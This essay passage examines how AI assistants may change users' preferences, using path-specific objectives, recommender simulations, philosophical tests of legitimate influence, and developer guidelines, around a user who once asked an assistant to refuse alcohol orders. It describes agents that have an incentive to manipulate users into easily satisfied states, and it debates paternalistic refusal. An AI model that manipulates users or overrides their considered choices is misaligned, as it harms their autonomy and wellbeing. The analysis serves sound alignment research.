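In the drinking example, the mixture removes the incentive to undermine a user's resolution but does not remove the lock-in. With equal weights and inaction as the baseline, the best policy for a user who starts out resolved is to decline every week, whatever the horizon. The initial ratings outweigh both the incentive to create an easily pleased drinking user and the expected relapse. For a user who starts out drinking, all three terms favour the order, so the assistant indulges for ever.

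### Ignoring effects that pass through the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* takes a different approach. It lets the assistant change the user but gives it no credit for the consequences. The developer divides the state into an ordinary part, S, and a "delicate" part, Z, which is easy to manipulate and hard to define a good reward for. A person's political beliefs are one example. The score of an action a is then the total it would earn if Z took the values it would have had under some default action, ā:

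U(a, Z_ā)

In a causal diagram, this cuts every path that runs from the action through the delicate state to the score. The program no longer has an instrumental control incentive over that state, but it can still plan ahead about everything else. For instance, an assistant could prepare next week's grocery order without gaining anything from how the user's preferences have changed by then.

The researchers illustrate the idea with a program that fetches an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is delicate, the program is scored as if they were still standing on the path, so pushing them gains nothing and the long way is the best choice.

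In another version, the program acts at random a tenth of the time and sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. When this happens, it takes the short way, and the researchers approve because it is adapting to a change it didn't try to cause. But the objective gives it no incentive to pull the person out.

The drinker's case is similar. If the cognitive state is delicate, and the score treats later states as following their natural course from the present one, an action can earn credit only through this week's rating, so the best policy is the same as under one-step reward. The assistant has no incentive to break the user's resolution, however long the horizon. Once the user has relapsed, it also has no incentive to help them recover, and its orders keep them drinking as a side effect.

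A second experiment measured such side effects in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. The researchers repeated each test 100 times. Users became more interested in whatever they saw and more loyal when they clicked. The researchers treated preferences as delicate, but loyalty as something a recommender could fairly try to earn.

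They tried three ways of estimating the delicate state's natural course. One simulated a trusted default policy, another used a simple rule for how preferences usually drift, and the last assumed preferences stayed at their starting values. All three slowed the change in preferences but did not stop it. They lost little accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. The simulated default policy did slightly better than the others. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat, and accurate ones shifted them faster because they showed people the same topics more often.

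Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving programs between copies of the environment. Moving them slowed learning at first, which also slowed the drift, but later it made the recommenders more accurate and the drift larger.

The objective is also hard to calculate outside a simulation. Beyond a single step, no experiment can show what reward an action would have received if it had affected the shopping basket without affecting the person. Developers therefore need a model of the user or extra assumptions, and these can be wrong.

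### Proposals for language models

Several papers from 2026 focus on keeping up with users as they change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a static reward model cannot follow preferences that shift with a person's expertise, urgency or emotional state. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows that a model can follow such shifts, at least in writing style. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on its interactions with a user who preferred, for example, short and casual answers. Its win rate started at parity and passed 85% after 50 interactions and 95% after 200. When the researchers changed the user's preferences, the model reversed what it had learned.

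An assistant that adapted like this would not hold to the user's original preferences after they changed, as it would under initial reward. With the drinker, though, it would behave much as it would under one-step reward, refusing to order alcohol while the user was resolved not to drink and ordering it soon after a relapse. The researchers set the style preferences themselves, so the experiment could not show whether the model would influence a user whose preferences were open to change.

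Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied the opposite danger, an assistant that keeps up too slowly. They represent a user's values V, the assistant's picture of those values M, and the values that would suit present circumstances E as points in the same space. Without random changes and the influence of other people, their equations are

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + λ(Vₜ − Mₜ)

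Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ + α(Mₜ − Vₜ) + w(Eₜ − Vₜ)

Here λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture, α is how strongly it draws the user towards that picture, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, it follows that the user's values settle at a fixed distance behind them:

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, α is zero and the distance is v/w. With α at 0.1 and λ at 0.05, the distance is three times as large. If the assistant never updates its picture, as under initial reward, the user falls further and further behind. The model can also produce what Tomašev and colleagues call trust traps. People use the assistant more when its picture matches them, so the two can stay close together while both fall behind their surroundings.

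Tomašev and colleagues conclude that static alignment risks locking in old values and that a more adaptive approach may be better. Their model supports this only for an assistant with nothing to gain from changing the user. The simulated assistant always draws people towards their own past values, never towards values that are easier to satisfy, so the model cannot show what rapid updating would do if the assistant had an incentive to influence the user.

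*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to retraining. In its model, a platform repeatedly trains on outputs that users have selected, while exposure to those outputs changes what users prefer. The developer chooses how much real data, if any, to mix in from a fixed set. This data constrains the training directly but affects users only through the outputs they later see.

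*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that influence is unavoidable, and proposes limits on it. The assistant would maximise an estimate of the user's wellbeing over the whole interaction, but only by policies that keep within those limits. The proposal divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to lasting values. One limit caps the total conflict between them:

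Σ γᵗ D(θₜ) ≤ ε

D measures how far the layers favour different actions, γ can give less weight to distant conflicts, and ε is the most conflict the developer will tolerate. D is high for a user who craves wine but values sobriety. The assistant could lower D by helping the user resist the craving, or by convincing the user that sobriety was never very important.

Another limit caps how dissatisfied the user can be with the whole history, judged from their final state. An assistant whose user ends up drinking and content would easily stay within this limit, just as it would score highly under final reward. The proposal also requires that the user be protected from manipulation and that their beliefs stay well grounded, and preventing the drinker's outcome would depend almost entirely on those two requirements. To use them in training, a developer would first have to specify which ways of changing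 a person's mind count as manipulation.

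## Which influence a user could accept

A rule against manipulation must define which ways of changing a person are unacceptable, and that definition cannot be derived from the mathematics of the DR-MDP. In the two examples from Carroll and colleagues, Bob's recommender can turn him into a conspiracy theorist and Diana's AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. The numbers are the same in both examples, but many people judge them differently.

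Anyone who thinks the two cases differ must be relying on a fact outside the model. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the correct objective "may sometimes be unidentifiable" from the structure alone.

Someone strict about consent could resist this conclusion by denying that the cases differ. Diana rates a nudge at −100 while she is tired, so on this view the trainer should leave her alone, just as the recommender should leave Bob alone. Someone else could object that the model is too simple. A fuller model could include Diana's next day, when she is neither tired nor fresh from exercise, and could record that Bob's new beliefs are false. That objection is reasonable, but the developer then has to know which facts to add. Philosophers have proposed several candidates, and the drinking example shows how much they disagree.

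The user asks the assistant to order alcohol, some weeks after asking it to refuse such requests. The table shows how the user would rate each response at three times. The last column follows from the example's assumption that refusing leaves the user resolved and placing the order leaves them drinking.

| Response to the evening request | Rating on the morning of the resolution | Rating on the evening itself | Rating the following week |
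|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | +2 | −5 | +2 |
| Indulge | −5 | +4 | +4 |

### Whether the person wants to have the desire

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires for things from desires about desires. Wanting a drink is a first-order desire, while wanting to be free of that craving is a second-order desire. The most important second-order desires are what Frankfurt called second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. A doctor who treats addiction might want to feel a craving, to understand patients better, without wanting to act on it. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition in its favour.

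Frankfurt described three people with the same addiction. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and sides with the wish to refrain. The willing addict is happy to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, follows whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is.

This test of influence assumes that people can take sides among their own desires, and that the desire they side with represents what they really want. If so, an assistant may strengthen that desire and should not undermine it. The assistant should therefore decline to order alcohol for a drinker who sides against the desire to drink, but may order it for one who sides with that desire. The test gives no answer for a wanton, someone who takes no side among their desires.

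The ratings in the table do not show which of the three the user is on the evening of the request, because all three might rate a refusal at −5 while craving a drink. The reward function, R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), cannot directly represent a second-order desire, because it takes the situation and the action as inputs but not the user's next cognitive state. A wish to be rid of the craving can show up only indirectly, as an opinion about what the assistant should do. The assistant could find out more by asking whether the user still stands by the earlier request.

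The test does help separate Bob from Diana, because many tired people wish they felt like exercising, while hardly anyone wishes they believed a conspiracy theory.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. If a third-order desire has to support it, the same question applies to that desire. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. This may describe what people do, but it doesn't explain why the assistant should trust an identification made in the morning over one made in the evening.

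A more practical problem is that the test covers only whether a person's desires fit together now, regardless of how they came to fit. Alice's assistant soothed her worries until she ate fast food without guilt. By the end, she wanted the food and was content to want it, so she passes the test as a willing eater. An assistant scored on second-order approval would have an incentive to change second-order desires too.

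### Whether they approve afterwards

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended arranging people's choices to make them better off, "as judged by themselves". A satellite navigation system easily meets this standard. It changes the driver's route but not where the driver wants to go, so it doesn't matter whether the driver judges it before or after the journey.

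In *"As Judged by Themselves"* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein examined harder cases, in which the influence also changes the values people use to judge it. Two plausible claims support asking people afterwards whether they approve. People are usually the best judges of their own lives, and someone who has lived through a change knows more about it than someone who has only imagined it. But if the influence produced the approval, the approval is weak evidence that the influence was good.

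Both responses to the drinker pass this test, because the user approves of either one a week later. If the assistant had to choose the response with the higher later approval, it would place the order, as under final reward. The problem also affects refusal, which most readers probably favour. A user who is glad of the refusal a week later is glad partly because it restored their resolution, so their gratitude does not prove that the assistant was right.

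### Whether they approve both before and after

A stricter test requires approval from the person both before and after the change. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has worked on how to choose when values will change, and on what could replace the test that Paul and Sunstein criticised. Requiring both approvals is the simplest way to take both selves seriously. ParetoUD is a related formal test, but it is stricter because it takes into account every state the user could reach, including those that never occur.

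For the drinker, the result depends on which moment counts as "before". If it is the morning of the resolution, declining passes (+2 and +2) and indulging fails (−5 and +4). If it is the evening of the request, declining fails (−5 and +2) and indulging passes (+4 and +4). The test protects a person from a change they would have rejected beforehand, but once that change has happened for other reasons, the test protects the new state in the same way.

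The test also blocks some influence that people would welcome. Diana rejects the nudge beforehand, so the trainer has to leave her on the couch, and for the same reason the recommender has to leave Bob alone. That is the right result for Bob, but the test cannot distinguish his case from Diana's.

Pettigrew's own account, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is more flexible. It combines a person's past, present and future values, giving a weight to each, so no single self has a veto. In the drinking example, suppose w is the weight on the resolved user's ratings. This weight is now a moral judgement rather than a count of who happened to rate, but the arithmetic is the same as for pooled ratings. Declining is best if w is above 5/7 (about 71%), indulging is best if w is below 4/9 (about 44%), and doing nothing is best in between.

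It is hard to say what should determine w. If it were the share of time the user would spend in each state without the assistant, the resolved user would eventually get a weight of one third, and the assistant would order alcohol. A developer could give the resolved state more weight because it contains the user's plans, or because the user chose it deliberately. These are good reasons, but the developer can't derive them from the ratings. The same is true of any reason for weighting Bob's original values more heavily than Diana's tired ones.

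### How the change came about

Another approach is to judge whether a change in someone's values is legitimate by how it happened, instead of by who approves of it. People's values often change, sometimes for the better. Whether a person is content with the result or regrets it doesn't settle whether the change was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues cite Nora Ammann (2024) on the difficulty of specifying which influence is legitimate.

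To apply the test, a developer has to define what makes a process legitimate. Reasonable conditions are that the person knows what the assistant is trying to do, that it tells them the truth, and that they can question it, stop it and reverse its effects. An assistant that tells a person with an alcohol addiction that one drink does no harm fails the second condition. One that openly declines, reminds the user of their request and offers to talk can meet all three.

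An assistant that only places the order can also meet every condition of the legitimacy test, because it tells no lies and does what the user asks. In the running example, the reassurance that accompanies the order fails the test, but the order itself may pass. "Indulge" combines two actions, persuading and serving, that a developer could treat differently.

The test can also distinguish between methods of influence within a single example. Diana's example does not specify how the trainer nudges her. Suggesting a short walk is different from making her ashamed of her body, even if she ends up energised and grateful in both cases.

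An evaluator can check a transcript for false claims or hidden aims without knowing the user's cognitive state, which makes these conditions practical to apply. Their main weakness is that they can miss slow change made up of acceptable steps. If the assistant fills a hundred orders, each requested and handled truthfully, the user may lose the resolution without any one conversation looking wrong. People can also dispute how the conditions apply to borderline cases. A photograph of a damaged liver is accurate and relevant, but it might also frighten someone out of thinking clearly.

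### Requests that bind a later self

The drinker's morning request is a kind of Ulysses contract, in which someone asks others to hold them to a decision even if they later object. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs for release. Jon Elster made the story a standard example for theorists of choice in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In psychiatry, someone with recurring episodes of illness can write down, while well, which treatment they want even if they refuse it during an episode.

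Ulysses's case is easy for several reasons. He knows in advance what he will ask for and why. His crew can see when the danger has passed, he will be released within hours, and releasing him too early would be fatal. The psychiatric version has another safeguard, since doctors usually have to judge that the person can no longer make the decision. A craving for wine does not normally remove that ability, so the drinker's request needs a different justification.

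Thomas Schelling, in *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice* (1984), described a cocaine clinic in Denver that let patients deter themselves from using the drug. A patient wrote a letter confessing to drug use, addressed to someone whose opinion mattered, such as a licensing board. The clinic would post it if a random test found cocaine. The patient could still take the drug, but the consequences would be much worse. An assistant could offer milder versions of this, such as messaging a friend before it places an order, or waiting until the next morning to place it.

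A delay can separate a craving from a considered change of mind if the craving passes before the delay ends. As an invented example, suppose that of 100 evening requests, 80 come from a passing craving and 20 from a considered decision, and that by the next morning 10% of the first group and 95% of the second would still make the request. The assistant would receive 8 + 19 = 27 repeated requests, and 19 of them, or 70%, would reflect a considered decision, up from 20% the evening before. In the running example, however, the states last much longer than a night. After a week left alone, 90% of drinking users would still be drinking, so a week's delay would filter out very little.

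The assistant can also spoil the test by what it does during the wait. In the running example, one refusal with support always restores the resolution, so nobody would repeat a request. A developer looking at the records would conclude that every refusal had been right, even for users who had thought carefully and decided to drink in moderation. The assistant should say little while the user decides, so that it can learn whether they really have changed their mind. But it should also offer the support they asked for, to help them through a craving, and no arrangement fully achieves both aims.

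The best time to settle this conflict is when the user makes the original request. The assistant can ask whether it covers wine for guests, how long it should last and how the user can cancel it. A user might say that a cancellation counts only if they make it in the morning and confirm it two days later. The assistant then has as good a reason to keep to the request when the user tries to cancel on a bad evening as it has to drop it once they have followed the agreed steps.

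If the user set no terms, the case for holding to their original request to refuse weakens with time. Waiting overnight does little harm if their change of mind turns out to be considered. Refusing for months means trusting an old instruction over a person who may have learned something since. Sudden withdrawal can be dangerous, so the assistant should not keep refusing a severely dependent user without medical help just because it promised to.

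### The case for obeying the evening request

The strongest objection to all of this is that users have authority over their own lives. For example, an adult might knowingly ask for a legal product for their own use, and the assistant might refuse because of something they said weeks ago. The person making the request now has to live with the refusal, and being free includes being able to change one's mind.

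The ordinary morality of promises seems to support the objection. If the assistant promised the user that it would refuse, the user can release it, as anyone who receives a promise can, and does so by saying "order the wine". A defender of the refusal has to reply that the promise was made to the user as they were that morning, and that this earlier self is no longer there to release the assistant. That reply treats the user as two people and gives the absent one power over the one who is present.

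Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that such reasoning can let someone who claims to know what a person's "real" self wants override what the person says and call this respect for their freedom. An assistant is in a worse position than most to make that claim. A friend who hides the bottles has known the user for years and has to face them the next day. An assistant has only a record of messages, cannot see the craving, and may apply the same rule to millions of people on behalf of a company that none of them chose as a guardian. If it wrongly refuses even a small share of them, it overrules many considered decisions.

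The objection is decisive against an assistant that guesses from a user's late-night orders that they would like it to start refusing. It is also very strong against a permanent refusal that the user cannot cancel. It is less convincing against a limited arrangement that the user set up, because setting it up was also an exercise of the user's authority. If nobody may ever hold a person to an earlier decision, people with predictable cravings lose one of their few ways of carrying out their plans. The user can also still walk to a shop if the assistant refuses an order.

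That last reply depends on how much of the user's life the assistant handles. If it only passes on grocery orders, its refusal is an inconvenience. But when it controls the household's payments and deliveries, and the user can no longer easily manage without it, refusing is a restriction few people would knowingly have accepted. The more a person relies on an assistant, the easier it should be to cancel such an arrangement.

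### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and both deal with the conflict between present requests and lasting interests. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the five values in the revised Spec is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

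Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage closest to the drinker's case. OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. OpenAI's examples are a person who might regret sending an angry email and one who might see that a choice harder in the moment better serves their "deeper commitments". The model can raise such points, but its forecast of what the user would conclude does not count as the user's decision.

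This partly resembles Frankfurt's test, since a deeper commitment is much like a desire the person sides with, but here the user has to do the siding. In the drinker's case, the passage supports reminding them of the morning request and asking whether they still stand by it. If they insist, the assistant should warn them and then let them go ahead, on Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's position. On that reading, the morning request is a reminder and does not bind the user.

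The drinker can answer that they made a decision on the morning of the resolution, and that the assistant would be following it rather than predicting one. OpenAI bases the whole document on faithfulness to human intent, but that principle doesn't determine which of two sincere intentions to follow. Ranking instructions by their source doesn't help either, because both come from the same user. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case because a short pause does little harm and many senders will be grateful for it. It is more difficult to decide what the assistant should do when the drinker has heard the reminder and still wants the wine.

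In *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document that Anthropic uses in training its assistant, Claude, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. They describe acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Claude can also give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

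The coding example is relevant to the drinker because in both cases an earlier statement can affect how the assistant should treat a later request. But Askell and Carlsmith also write that people may make their own choices about their own lives, even harmful ones. If someone decides to do something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect the decision. Ordering the wine risks "enabling unhealthy patterns", which they say people see as corrosive, while refusing risks the paternalism and moralising that they say people see as disrespectful. Anthropic generally prefers to train judgement for such conflicts rather than set a rule.

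Askell and Carlsmith do see value in firm commitments, especially when errors would be very damaging, when judgement may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give others a reason to manipulate the model. Some of these conditions apply to the drinker, who expects to argue with the assistant on a bad evening and wants it not to give way. Anthropic reserves absolute rules for a short list of extreme cases, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties.

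The clearest overlap with the tests is in how Claude may influence a user. Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Claude may share evidence, give arguments and appeal to emotions where this is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. They define deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. Under these rules, Claude may not tell the drinker that one drink does no harm, however pleased the drinker would be to hear it. Claude should also be open about declining, so it could not pretend that the shop had run out of wine.

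"Endorse on reflection" is less precise, because what a person would endorse can depend on their state when they start reflecting and on what the assistant brings to their attention. A user who has resolved not to drink and one who is drinking could both think carefully and reach different conclusions. OpenAI reduces this problem by leaving the conclusion to the user, though the assistant still chooses which considerations to raise. Askell and Carlsmith's standard for reliance often requires Claude to estimate what the user would conclude, which lets it do more to protect users but also gives it more chances to misjudge them.

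A user who wants a binding arrangement may do better to have someone else enforce it. Both companies let developers build products on their models and restrict what those products do. A developer could offer a household assistant that never orders alcohol, and the drinker could choose it on the morning of the resolution. On a bad evening, the drinker could not remove the developer's restriction by asking the assistant, much as Schelling's patients relied on the clinic. The drinker could still switch to another product, which takes more effort than sending a message but keeps the decision theirs.

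Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe, partly because training requires turning the written principles into scores. An evaluator who sees only the evening's conversation can check whether the assistant lied about the risks of drinking, but not whether a refusal honoured a request the user had made weeks earlier.
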